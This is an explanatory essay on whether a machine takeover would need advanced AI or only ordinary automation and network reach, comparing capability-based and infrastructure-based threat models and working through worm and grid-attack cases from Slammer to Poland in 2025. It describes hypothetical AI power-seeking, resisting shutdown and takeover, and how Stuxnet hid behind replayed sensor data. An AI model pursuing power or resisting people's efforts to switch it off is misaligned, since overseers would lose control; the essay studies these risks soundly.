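# Does a machine takeover require advanced AI, or only ordinary automation and connectivity?

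## What the question asks, and the two kinds of threat model

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which machines gain control over the decisions that matter to humanity and people cannot take it back. The idea first appeared in fiction. Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot", is about manufactured workers who revolt. Over the past two decades philosophers and computer scientists have studied the idea, and they disagree about how intelligent the machines would have to be. Some think that only a highly intelligent system could defeat billions of people. Others argue that network links and authority make even simple systems dangerous enough, and point to the ordinary computers that already run pumps, markets and weapons. The disagreement matters in practice because a government worried about intelligence will watch the laboratories that build the most capable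 models, while one worried about connections will want to know which computers run the water supply and whether the staff can still run it by hand.

### Disruption, takeover and extinction

Part of the disagreement is only apparent, because people use the same words for different outcomes. Suppose a faulty program cuts off a country's electricity for a week. Some people die and firms lose billions before engineers restore the supply. This is disruption, meaning serious damage or loss of service from which people recover while keeping control. Kaj Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, considers an AI that launches its plan too early and causes "merely" hundreds of millions of deaths. That would also be disruption if the survivors remained in charge and rebuilt.

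People cannot reverse a takeover, but it could in principle happen without a single death. Extinction, the death of all humans, does not require a takeover. A machine could end humanity without ruling anything if it set off a war that killed everyone and destroyed its own hardware.

Policy documents mostly use a looser phrase, "loss of control", which covers parts of all three outcomes. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI* (2025) quotes two official definitions. In the International AI Safety Report, AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". In the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, people lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which could include a brief loss that they recover from.

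Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, a study from the safety organisation Apollo Research, grade scenarios on two axes: severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to stop the harm). They call the mildest grade deviation. Bounded loss of control does great damage that people can still contain, perhaps with great sacrifice. Strict loss of control, such as extinction, is maximally severe and permanent. Deviation and bounded loss of control both count as disruption. A takeover that leaves people alive has no obvious place in the scheme, because Stix and colleagues leave human disempowerment out of their scope. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) restates the strict grade as high severity with high persistence, which would include such a takeover.

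A definition can also settle the question before anyone looks at a case. Among the definitions that Stix and colleagues collected, the Gladstone Action Plan's describes a future AI "so capable that it escapes all human efforts to contain its impact". By this definition, losing control requires advanced AI. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) instead defines control as setting goals and reaching them, so people can lose degrees of control to AI far below superintelligence, and have long been able to. This is true under that definition, but people reverse many such losses. The question is only worth asking if "takeover" implies a permanent loss of control and doesn't specify how intelligent the machine must be.

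### From a thermostat to superintelligence

Ordinary automation follows fixed rules or narrow learned functions and does no general planning. A thermostat is the standard example. A spam filter also counts, although it learned its rules from data.

An AI agent works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. If a user asks one to arrange a trip, it might compare flights, fill in forms, and try another airline when a payment fails.

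Human-level AI could do roughly any intellectual task that a skilled person can. It would be like a remote colleague who does the accounts this month and could learn to draft contracts by the next. People use the term loosely. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report he wrote at the foundation Open Philanthropy, lists several meanings. They range from one system "as intelligent" as a person to the one he prefers, a level of automation at which unaided machines do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers.

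A superintelligence would be far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. A chess program on a phone can already beat any grandmaster, and a superintelligence would have a similar advantage in areas such as scientific research and negotiation.

The scale is rough. The step from automation to agents depends as much on how a system works as on how intelligent it is, and a system can be much better at some tasks than others. Sotala argues that an AI might have the "crucial capabilities" for a takeover and remain "dumb" in other respects. The capabilities he discusses are social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare. So someone who says that a takeover requires advanced AI need not mean superintelligence.

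### Danger from what a system can work out

In a capability-based threat model, the danger comes from what a system can work out and do. The best-known term in this kind of model, "decisive strategic advantage", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). In the wording Sotala quotes, an AI has this when its "technological and other advantages" are enough for "complete world domination".

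Whether anyone could get so far ahead depends on the size of the lead and the speed of progress. Katja Grace (2014) explains why in *Superintelligence 7*, a summary of Bostrom's chapter for an online reading group. In the historical examples, leading projects were a few months to a few years ahead of the next. If AI improves slowly, a lead of that size means little because rivals soon develop similar systems. If a system goes from modest ability to far beyond the human level within weeks, the same lead is enormous. Even a rival whose own rapid improvement has already begun may be far inferior when the leader finishes. The leader could then establish what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single agency strong enough to solve all the major problems of global coordination.

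The AI researcher Paul Christiano doubts this, in a dissent that Grace prints with her summary. He argues that new technologies usually spread, and that a small group with a technical lead still does research more slowly than the rest of the world. He estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he finds conceivable but unlikely. A 1,000-fold jump would leave it smaller than the world's militaries.

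Grace adds that even if the jump occurs, copies of one program might together outproduce all of humanity and still have no strategic advantage, because different owners control them and they do not act as a unit. The advantage also depends on the opposition. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It also notes that domination may be much harder than destruction, since the winner may have to be safe from future attacks as well.

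Carlsmith argues that many AI systems of similar ability could together leave humanity without power, much as humans collectively have power over chimpanzees without any one person ruling them. His version of the capability-based model doesn't require a single dominant system or a sudden jump in capability. He focuses on systems that meet three conditions at once.

- **Advanced capability**: the system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world. Carlsmith mentions scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military and political strategy. Many smaller programs working together can meet the condition.
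- **Agentic planning**: the system makes and carries out plans, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of models of the world. A thermostat fails. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, passes.
- **Strategic awareness**: those models are broad enough to represent what gaining or keeping power over people would bring about. Such a system could work out, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off. AlphaGo fails, because its model covers only the board, and Carlsmith thinks that self-driving cars fail as well.

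The argument depends on each condition for a different reason. Without advanced capability, a bid for power would not be a serious threat to everyone. Without planning, a system would not seek power as a means to its objectives. A superb planner that models only a Go board cannot represent control over people, so it cannot plan to gain that control.

Carlsmith bases these conditions on a contrast with ordinary accidents, whose damage he calls passive. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it does not try to evade cleanup. AI systems that do not seek power may also cause a lot of harm, he writes, but that harm tends not to exceed what their existing power allows, and they will not try to keep that power when people intervene. Computer viruses are a closer analogy because their makers design them to spread, but he thinks they still lack the relevant agency and intelligence. His conditions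 do not require human-level AI or superintelligence. He leans toward making them necessary for the danger rather than sufficient, so some systems that meet all three might not be very threatening.

Carlsmith argues that it is "much harder to see" why people would fail to notice, contain and correct a passive failure before it grew to the largest scale, but this does not show that they could not fail. He also assumes that people want to switch the machine off and can manage without it.

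### Danger from what a system is connected to

A city that cannot pump water without its computers may not be able to shut them down. An infrastructure-based threat model starts from situations like this one, where the danger comes from what systems connect to, what they control, and what people rely on them for.

In *The Internet of Things Will Be the World's Biggest Robot*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2016) writes that people are building "a world-sized robot" without realising it. The Internet of Things consists of everyday objects, such as thermostats, cars and light bulbs, that contain a computer and a network link. Schneier divides it into three parts. Sensors collect data about people and their surroundings. Software, much of it on distant servers, interprets the data and works out what to do. Actuators then move or switch things in the physical world. In his traffic example,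 phones report their locations and map services infer where the congestion is. Once driverless cars join the network, they steer around the congestion without anyone deciding anything.

This robot has no single mind or aim. Companies and governments control large parts of it, individuals control small ones, and its overall behaviour results from "millions of tiny goals and billions of interactions". People can turn off pieces of it, but Schneier expects the whole to stay on.

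He expected the robot to be mostly benign, though also useful to criminals, hackers and totalitarian governments, and he did not predict a takeover. As a remedy, he proposed a government department of technology policy. His description matters to the takeover question mainly because much of the physical reach a hostile system would need may already exist, installed by people for their own convenience. Sotala makes a similar point about authority, noting that whoever controls a nuclear power's arsenal could start a third world war with merely human intelligence.

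Stix and colleagues make much the same distinction for AI systems. They call a system's capabilities and propensities (what it can do and what it tends to do) intrinsic factors. Extrinsic factors are the setting in which people deploy the system, the tools and resources it can reach, and its permissions. Stix and colleagues concentrate on the extrinsic factors because researchers do not yet understand the role of the intrinsic ones. They also argue that an AI with exactly the right goals might still cause a disaster by malfunctioning, if it had enough access. This gives the infrastructure-based model limited support, since the systems they have in mind are future and highly advanced.

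Control might also pass to machines without any malfunction. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* describes a "passive" loss of control in which people delegate important decisions to AI because competitors do so or because they trust its judgement. The philosopher Daniel Dennett raised a related concern when he warned about clueless machines.

The two models can be combined. Carlsmith writes that the success of a bid for power depends on both the system's capability and the strength of the constraints and opposition it meets, and Holden Karnofsky's scenario of very large numbers of human-level AIs relies on quantity as well as skill. The models differ on what happens with a system that has limited capability but very wide reach. Under the capability-based model, people eventually switch it off, but under the infrastructure-based model, too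 much may depend on it for them to do so.

### Five questions to ask of every case

Abstract argument is unlikely to settle this. Actual incidents help more, provided one asks the same things of each.

1. **Who supplied the aim?** A person may have chosen the target, the system may have arrived at the goal itself, or there may have been no aim at all, only a bug. If a person goes on steering, the machine is that person's weapon, and any takeover is a human one.
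2. **How did the system gain access?** Sometimes people hand over the accounts and permissions. Sometimes the system breaks in, or finds a door that someone left open.
3. **What was the effect in the world?** Lost files and dark cities are effects of one kind, and a change in who makes the decisions is another.
4. **Did the system adapt when people resisted?** A program with a single trick stops working once people close the hole it uses.
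5. **Could it have gone on without people?** Computers need electricity, spare parts and repairs, and at present people provide them.

Access and effect are enough to explain an accidental disruption, and sabotage adds an aim. Suppose a bad software update turns every traffic light in a city red. The manufacturer's update channel provided the access, the effect is gridlock, and nobody intended it. The lights do nothing to hinder the engineers who switch them to manual control, and they would go dark if the power company stopped work.

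A takeover seems to need an answer to all five questions, because it has to last and people have to be unable to undo it. Any control over decisions requires access and effects, and lasting control also requires an aim to give it steady direction. People who notice that they are losing control will normally try to get it back by changing passwords, cutting cables or, as a last resort, bombing data centres, and a system that cannot adapt will probably lose to one of these measures. If the system still depends on people for power and repairs, they can also defeat it by refusing to do that work.

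The five questions help analyse cases, but they don't establish what a takeover requires. Two of them, whether the system adapted and whether it maintained itself, may favour the capability-based model. Asking whether a system adapted assumes that somebody resisted. If nobody resists, because the system is useful or because stopping it would cost too much, it can keep control without adapting, and it doesn't need to maintain itself because people will keep maintaining it. A "no" to either question therefore counts against a takeover only if people had both the will and the means to switch the system off.

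## Programs that spread by themselves: Slammer, NotPetya and the runaway network

In December 2020 Miles Fidelman watched yet another television show in which an AI wipes out humanity to preserve itself. Afterwards he wrote to the mailing list of the North American Network Operators' Group, whose members run large computer networks, and started a thread called *The Real AI Threat?* (2020). He suggested that the people on the list should look at their own tools. Operators already had programs that added computers when demand rose, programs that responded to attacks, and programs that searched for security weaknesses. Fidelman imagined what might happen if someone joined them together:

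1. A learning algorithm detects that it needs more computing resources.
2. It uses the library of known weaknesses to find other systems with capacity to spare, and attaches them.
3. Nothing limits the demand, so it goes on attaching machines.

No part of this arrangement understands what it is doing. Fidelman compared the result to what spam programs had done to email.

Mel Beckman, another member of the list, thought the word "AI" only confused matters. Beckman wrote that all automation carries risk and that machine learning is just more automation, built for particular tasks. Rockets and naval guns also blow up without safeguards, and the engineers are then at fault. On this view, the scenario is bad engineering, and the remedy is well known. A cap on the number of machines a program may add would presumably be enough.

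Fidelman accepted nearly all of this but denied that it helped. He answered that the trouble comes from positive feedback loops, in which a system's output creates more demand for the same output. Whether people call the result a machine fighting for survival or bad engineering, he said, "it will kill us a lot sooner" than the AI of fiction. When another operator asked who would build such a thing, Fidelman said that people were taking a joke literally and fell back on the narrower claim that a badly engineered defence against floods of hostile traffic could go on consuming resources until systems crashed in many places. Beckman still denied that this was a real risk and added that fear of AI leads policymakers to waste billions.

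The best evidence in the thread came from Valdis Klētnieks, who recalled installing a network monitoring system many years earlier. The staff set it to discover the network automatically, and everyone went home after it had found the machines on campus and seemed to have finished. By the next morning it had clogged the organisation's outside line by trying to probe a large part of the Internet in the northeastern United States. This was a small case of Fidelman's feedback loop, and the harm was limited to one slow line.

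Beckman's remedy works only if the builder wants safeguards. People who write worms, which are programs that copy themselves from computer to computer without human help, leave safeguards out on purpose. A worm keeps repeating Fidelman's second step, so real worms give some idea of how far a process without intelligence can go.

### Slammer

The worm Slammer appeared shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003. It infected computers by exploiting a weakness in Microsoft's database software that a researcher had discovered in July 2002. Microsoft had long since released an update that fixed the weakness, but many owners had not installed it.

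Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *Slammer Worm Dissection*, reconstructed the spread from traffic that reached blocks of Internet addresses they could monitor. One of their best records came from an unused network, where almost all incoming traffic was stray probes. Because the worm tried addresses at random, they could use the rate of probes in a small block to estimate the rate across the whole Internet. They counted 74,856 infected addresses in the first 30 minutes, and they treat 75,000 as a minimum because mistakes in the worm's code hid some infected machines from their monitors. Slammer reached more than 90% of vulnerable computers within ten minutes. An earlier report by the same group, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003), estimates that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds during the first minute, give or take a second.

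Slammer was 376 bytes long, about as much text as three or four sentences. Moore and colleagues judged that its author was a decent but unremarkable programmer who borrowed much of the code and made three minor mistakes in the part that picked addresses.

Slammer contained no instructions to damage anything, but infected machines sent out copies of it as fast as their connections allowed, which choked the networks around them. Airlines cancelled flights, part of Bank of America's cash machine network failed, and data-entry terminals for the emergency telephone service in Bellevue, Washington, went down. These effects depended almost entirely on access rather than intelligence, since tens of thousands of computers with the same open weakness were reachable from anywhere in the world.

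Within an hour many sites were blocking the worm's traffic, and the flood subsided. That was quick by ordinary standards, but Slammer had already infected almost every machine it could, so the blocking did nothing to limit its spread. The operators were lucky that hardly any important traffic resembled the worm's. Moore and colleagues think that if it had spread through a service that everyone uses, such as the web, blocking it might have done more harm than the worm itself. The infrastructure-based model predicts this difficulty, because people can easily shut off a channel only if they don't need it.

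Moore and colleagues concluded that system administrators cannot respond at such speeds and that defences against worms must be automatic. This seems right, and it is a reason to install the automatic threat response on Fidelman's list.

### How fast a worm can grow

The mathematics was available before Slammer. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, had fitted an equation to Code Red, a worm that infected several hundred thousand web servers in July 2001. It is the logistic equation, which also describes epidemics in a population of fixed size. Written for the number of infected machines, it is

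dI/dt = bI(1 − I/N)

where

- I is the number of infected machines at time t, and dI/dt is the rate at which new infections occur;
- N is the total number of vulnerable machines, including the infected ones;
- b is the number of vulnerable machines that one infected machine finds per unit of time at the start.

Together the infected machines find bI vulnerable machines per second. A fraction I/N of those already have the worm, so the number of new infections per second is bI(1 − I/N). Staniford and colleagues write the same equation for the infected proportion, a = I/N, with K in place of b.

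At the start, I/N is close to zero, so the equation reduces to dI/dt = bI. This is exponential growth with a doubling time of (ln 2)/b, or about 0.693/b. Slammer's doubling time of 8.5 seconds implies a b of about 0.082 per second, so each infected machine infected another roughly every 12 seconds.

Suppose that the worm starts on one machine and the number of infected machines doubles every 8.5 seconds. After one minute about 130 machines have it, few enough that most operators would notice nothing. After two minutes about 18,000 have it. Reaching 75,000 takes a little over 16 doublings, or about 2.3 minutes.

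Slammer did not grow that fast, for two reasons. One is that as the infection spreads, more probes hit machines that already have the worm, which the factor 1 − I/N accounts for. With N set at 75,000, pure doubling would infect every machine in 2.3 minutes. The full equation gives only half infected by then, and 90% at about 2.7 minutes.

The other reason is that b did not stay constant. Slammer's copies competed for the same network connections, and after about three minutes large parts of the Internet had no capacity left for them. In the early phase each copy sent an average of about 4,000 probes per second. At that rate, 75,000 infected machines would have sent 300 million per second, but Moore and colleagues estimated that the total levelled off at somewhat more than 55 million. A runaway process of Fidelman's kind would face similar limits, because both the supply of vulnerable machines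 and the capacity of the lines between them are finite.

Patching slows a worm by lowering b, since a random probe is less likely to find a vulnerable machine when fewer remain. This effect was measurable in Code Red, which stopped spreading after its first outbreak in July because of a date built into the program, then started again on 1 August. Staniford and colleagues estimated b at about 1.8 per hour in the first outbreak and 0.7 in the second. Because the program was the same both times, they inferred that owners had fixed slightly more than half of the vulnerable servers in the 11 days between.

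### NotPetya and the server in Ghana

Slammer did its damage as a side effect of copying itself, whereas NotPetya destroyed the data on the machines it reached. Russian military intelligence released NotPetya against Ukrainian organisations on 27 June 2017 to cripple the country's critical infrastructure, according to work by New York Fed economists reported in Auto Remarketing's *3 suggestions for handling cybercrime from 3 New York Fed economists*. The program spread beyond Ukraine, and the usual estimate of the total damage, which the economists also cite, is $10 billion.

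Once NotPetya was inside a company, nobody had time to intervene. "By the second you saw it, your data center was already gone," said Craig Williams of Talos, Cisco's security division, in an interview that InsideHook quotes.

The best-known victim is the Danish shipping company A.P. Moller-Maersk. Boing Boing's *The true story of Notpetya* (2018) reports that its ships' own systems were fine, but the company could not distribute their loads or take on new cargo, and its port gates would not open. Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Petya Ransomware Cyber-Attack on Maersk* counts 17 affected terminals, with shutdowns or severe slowdowns at ports including Rotterdam, Los Angeles and Nhava Sheva in India. Staff organised what they could over WhatsApp and on Post-it notes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cyberattack cost Maersk as much as $300 million and disrupted operations* (2017).

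To recover, Maersk needed a working copy of its domain controllers, the servers that record who may log in to which parts of a network. It had about 150 of them, according to The Cipher Brief's *Ruminations on the most devastating cyber attack in history*, and relied on them to back each other up. This protected the company against the failure of any one server, but the links between the servers made them all vulnerable together, and NotPetya corrupted all but one at once. The remaining server, in a remote office in Ghana, survived because a blackout had taken it offline shortly before the attack. Administrators telephoned hundreds of colleagues around the world before they found it (Bekker, 2018, quoting *Wired*).

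Maersk then reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days. Its chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, gave these figures at the World Economic Forum in January 2018, as ITPro's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack* reports. He said such a rebuild would normally take six months, and that the volume of goods fell by only 20% in the meantime, according to CIO Dive. The company's annual report, quoted in FreshPlaza's *Maersk experiences increasing turnover on growing container market*, put the loss at $250 million to $300 million. Snabe was presenting the recovery as an achievement, so the 20% figure may understate the drop. If it is roughly right, people using telephones and paper kept most of the goods moving at one of the world's largest shipping companies. Engineers use the term "manual fallback" for people's ability to run things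 by hand when the computers fail or cannot be trusted.

Much of the harm from NotPetya fell on firms it never infected. In *Pirates without borders*, Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2023) studied the customers of the companies it hit directly and found that losses passed down the supply chain, amplifying the initial drop in profits fourfold. Customers with fewer alternative suppliers lost more. The amplification resulted from customers' dependence on suppliers that had stopped working, and it didn't require a more intelligent program.

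### Shai-Hulud and the package registry

As recently as September 2025, a worm of this sort called Shai-Hulud spread through npm, a public registry owned by GitHub. JavaScript programmers download ready-made packages from it to build their software. Developers publish more than 30,000 packages there every day, by GitHub's count, and one package often depends on many others. The worm collected login credentials from developers' machines, sent them to the attackers, and used them to publish infected versions of other packages in the developers' names, so these looked like ordinary, authorized updates.

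Official counts of the packages Shai-Hulud compromised differ. CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert the American cybersecurity agency issued on 23 September, gives more than 500. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing Supply Chain Attack Involving npm Packages* (2025), issued the same day, gives over 180. The higher figure is probably closer, because it agrees with the first-hand account in GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025). GitHub learned of the worm on 14 September, removed more than 500 packages, and stopped the copying by blocking uploads that contained the worm's known traces. It credits this action, and that of volunteer maintainers, with preventing an "endless stream of attacks". GitHub has reasons to praise its own response, but the explanation is plausible because Shai-Hulud, unlike Slammer, which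 spread directly between computers all over the world, had to pass through one registry, where the owner could block it.

The worm itself contained no AI. Unit 42 (2025), the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has "moderate confidence" that the attackers used a language model to write part of the code, because the code contains explanatory comments and emojis. That would have saved them some work but would not have given the finished program any ability to plan.

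A second version appeared in November 2025. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that it compromised 796 packages with more than 20 million downloads a week. If the program could neither steal credentials nor send them out, it tried to erase the user's files. The paper cautions that nobody has shown that every infection reached this stage.

### Who adapted, and who did not

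The November version differed from the September one because people had rewritten it. GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025) describes the short interval between the versions as a sign of an organised group that studied the defences and worked around them. People also intervened in the spread of a related worm, ChainDrop, which infected over 400 npm packages in August 2026. Unit 42 (2026) observed its operators change where the running copies sent stolen data without updating the copies.

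Operators who revise their worm can therefore respond to countermeasures, and such a campaign may last for years. But the operators supply the intelligence, so any takeover would be theirs, not the worm's. Slammer had nobody to revise it, and because it depended on one weakness, it could not infect a patched machine. Another member of the network operators' list, J. Hellenthal, proposed to start worrying when a program rewrites itself and adds its own features. None of these worms did that, which is one reason to treat the AI agents that reached outside systems in 2026 as a separate case.

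The worms were also built only to spread, steal or destroy. After NotPetya wiped Maersk's servers, neither the company, the program nor the people who released it could direct Maersk's cargo. Lasting control over shipping would require keeping the servers running and using them to issue orders that port staff continued to follow. Nothing in NotPetya's code represented ships, ports or orders. Even with Stuxnet, a worm built to damage particular machinery, the makers chose the target.

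A program that cannot adapt may still survive for a long time if nobody removes it. Code Red came back every month after August 2001, and Staniford and colleagues could not explain why it gained strength each time. Moore and colleagues point out that a slightly more sophisticated Slammer might have stopped sending probes once it had infected everything. Experts would then have needed hours or days to identify the attack, and the program could have remained unnoticed on many of the 75,000 machines, available for later harm. Persistence therefore does not require much intelligence, but such a program survives only because nobody notices it, and it loses that protection as soon as it starts to interfere with decisions that people care about. It also depends on the machines' owners to pay for the electricity it runs on.

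The worms support part of each position in the argument between Fidelman and Beckman. Beckman was right that remedies existed. Slammer's victims could have installed a patch that Microsoft had released months before. npm had offered a safer way to publish packages since July 2025, two months before Shai-Hulud, but GitHub had let developers adopt it at their own pace. By July 2026, as GitHub (2026) reports, it had added an optional second approval before publication and a default three-day delay before its update tool proposes a new version of a package, but ChainDrop spread the following month.

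So competent engineering helps only where somebody applies it, and thousands of separate owners will not all do so in time. Fidelman was right to expect serious damage from programs with no intelligence, but he had less reason to compare that damage with a machine takeover. His own revised scenario ends with widespread system crashes, and a process that crashes the computers it runs on also stops itself. The result is disruption, with people still in charge when they come to repair it.

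## Attacks on machinery through networks: Stuxnet, the Ukrainian grid and fleets of robots

NotPetya and the other worms did their damage inside computers. An attacker who wants to break a turbine or black out a city through a network has to work through an industrial control system, the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps, breakers and centrifuges. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013), an analysis of the Stuxnet worm, divides such an attack into three layers. Ordinary computers carry the program to the site. The controllers then give the machinery harmful commands. Finally, the commands damage the machinery, but only if they exploit a physical weakness in it.

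Slammer needed only the first layer, which is much the same everywhere. The other two layers differ from plant to plant, so a program that can reach a machine may still be unable to do anything useful with it.

### Stuxnet at Natanz

Iran enriched uranium at Natanz in centrifuges, cylinders that spin fast enough to separate lighter uranium atoms from heavier ones. According to Langner, its standard model, the IR-1, was an obsolete design that Iran never managed to run reliably. Iran compensated by using many centrifuges, since it could build them faster than they broke. When one began to vibrate, a protection system closed the valves around it, and engineers replaced the centrifuge while the rest kept running.

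Stuxnet turned this arrangement against the plant. *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (Institute for Science and International Security, 2013) describes an early version, apparently active by late 2007, that secretly closed valves in six of the 18 groups of centrifuges in one part of the plant. This was meant to raise the gas pressure until the rotors failed. A later, much simpler version changed the rotors' speed instead.

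The early version of Stuxnet recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop during the attack, according to *Next Year's Wars*, an article about the worm reposted on Seenthis. The false readings deceived both the control room staff and the alarm software. Carlsmith's argument that people would notice and contain a passive failure does not cover a case like this, because Stuxnet's makers built it to hide.

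It is uncertain how much Stuxnet destroyed. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) used international nuclear inspectors' reports to estimate that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, a little over a tenth of the 8,692 installed at the peak. Officials close to the inspectors said that up to a tenth could fail in an ordinary year. If Stuxnet was responsible, it caused roughly a year's normal breakage in a few months. Albright and colleagues called their assessment preliminary and considered other causes, such as a badly made batch of centrifuges. Langner adds that nobody has published how many controllers the worm infected.

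The plant kept working, and its output of enriched uranium rose during the same months, though Albright and colleagues suspect it would have risen further without the attack. In a later analysis, reported by Dawn, they called the attack's effect significant but found that Iran had kept adding to its stockpile. Rebecca Slayton, in the Belfer Center's *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, estimates that the attack delayed the nuclear programme by less than three months.

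Slayton attributes the attack to the United States and Israel and argues that it probably cost them far more than it cost Iran. The main expense was intelligence. To damage a centrifuge covertly, the attackers had to know the detailed settings that controlled its pressure. Engineers tend to share such knowledge without writing it down, so the attackers needed spies on the ground to get it. Langner, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on Stuxnet* (2013), estimates that well over half the development cost went into hiding the attack. The attackers had to build a working copy of a group of IR-1 centrifuges and run it with real uranium gas.

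Stuxnet probably also relied on people to reach the machines. The control systems at Natanz had no link to the internet, so Albright and colleagues think that it must have arrived on a removable drive, which an employee may have carried in without knowing what was on it. Disconnecting a machine from the network therefore protects it less than one might expect if staff still move files in and out.

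Once inside, the program followed fixed rules. The later version attacked only if the plant had enough motor-speed controllers of two particular makes. Stuxnet spread far beyond its target, but this condition ruled out an attack from almost all the computers it reached. It could not adapt its attack to a different kind of plant.

Langner gives some reason to think that a machine could have done the work of the spies and engineers. He argues that the method behind Stuxnet is general, that students could learn it, and that it could "ultimately be implemented in algorithms". He also expects later attackers to need fewer resources, because they may not care about hiding. But Slayton's point about unwritten knowledge suggests that even a very intelligent system could not find in a plant's computers what nobody had put there. It might ask the engineers or infer the answer from how the equipment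 behaves, but either would require much more than access to the computers.

The two claims are compatible, because crude damage is easier to cause than precise, secret damage. But crude damage would be no more useful for a takeover than wiping Maersk's servers was. Keeping a country's generators running takes the same detailed knowledge that made Stuxnet expensive.

### Two blackouts in Ukraine

The attack on Ukraine's grid on 23 December 2015 depended on people even while it was under way. Intruders entered the networks of three regional electricity companies and struck all of them within 30 minutes, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. According to CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), several people outside the companies opened the breakers, the large switches that connect and disconnect power lines, by remote control. The companies believed the intruders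 had obtained genuine logins beforehand.

At the end of the attack, the attackers also erased company computers and disabled equipment at the substations, which the American investigators believed was meant to delay repairs. *Power grid cyberattack in Ukraine (2015)*, a case summary from the NATO-affiliated research centre CCDCOE, reports that they flooded a call centre with calls so that customers could not report the outage. CISA's account rests largely on interviews with staff because its team could not examine the technical evidence independently, but the interviews were consistent with each other and with documents.

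None of this cut the power for long. SANS, a security training institute, and E-ISAC, the electricity industry's information-sharing centre, report that 30 substations were disconnected for three hours. Operators switched to manual mode, and CCDCOE notes that staff had to restore the substations on site. Opening a breaker does not damage it, so someone on site can close it again whatever state the computers are in. The attackers had destroyed the means of remote control, and the companies operated without it for a time.

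Electricity came back within hours, but the automation took much longer to restore, and in the meantime people had to do the work that computers used to do. All three companies were still operating under constraints when CISA published its account two months after the attack.

The blackout of December 2016 was smaller. Part of Kyiv lost power late on 17 December, and engineers at the national grid company, Ukrenergo, switched equipment to manual control. C4ISRNET (2017) reports that power was back by 1:05 a.m., after little more than an hour. The engineers restored it before they knew whether the cause was an equipment failure or another attack. Manual fallback has an important advantage here, because finding and removing a hostile program first would have taken far longer.

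Manual fallback works only if the equipment still has hand-operated controls, enough people know how to use them, and those people can reach the site. CISA recommends that companies prepare and practise for the case in which the control system is actively working against safe operation. A company that has cut its field staff because everything runs remotely cannot switch to manual operation at short notice. The infrastructure-based model centres on this kind of dependence.

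### The attacks on Polish energy sites in December 2025

On 29 December 2025, ten years after the first Ukrainian blackout, attackers struck Poland's energy system during cold weather and snowstorms. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, compares the attacks to arson because their only purpose was destruction. The attackers targeted at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a large plant that produces electricity and heat for almost half a million customers.

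At the farms, the attackers damaged the devices that let the grid operator monitor and control each site remotely. The operator lost contact, but the farms kept producing electricity. The attackers had enough access to interrupt production too. According to CERT Polska, losing all 30 farms together would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time. Large grids can survive the sudden loss of a fair amount of generation, so an attacker trying to destabilise the grid would have needed to disable many more sites, or much larger ones, at once.

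At the large heat and power plant, the attackers tried to erase the data on the company's computers, but protective software detected and blocked their program. The attempt came at the end of a long intrusion, with suspicious activity beginning in March. Much of the early work took place during office hours, which suggests that people at desks were doing it. CERT Polska could not fully confirm that the spring and December intruders were the same. The destruction at the farms was at least partly automated, but the program was rigid. When it failed on one device, it did not go on to the remaining devices in that part of the network.

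A second heat and power plant, which supplies about 50,000 residents, fared worse. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026), intruders attacked its control systems at about 7:00 a.m. and shut down a steam turbine and the plant's water treatment system. Recovery began at about 7:30, while the intruders were still active in the network, and customers lost neither heat nor electricity, The Hacker News (2026) reports. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) credits the plant operators' prompt response.

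Those operators did not know they were under attack. Maintenance was going on over the Christmas period, and they first blamed a contractor's mistake, according to The Record. As at Ukrenergo, people who knew the equipment could get it working before they knew what had gone wrong. But a team that thinks it is correcting an accident has no reason to look for an intruder. CERT Polska needed more than three months to reconstruct what had happened.

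The first official account understated the attack's effects. In January the Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, said that two heat and power plants had been among the targets, while the government's summary on gov.pl (2026) reported no blackout "or other negative consequences". CERT Polska's August report corrects this account, since a turbine did stop briefly. The correction reflects poorly on Polish defences, which makes the report's statement that heating continued more credible.

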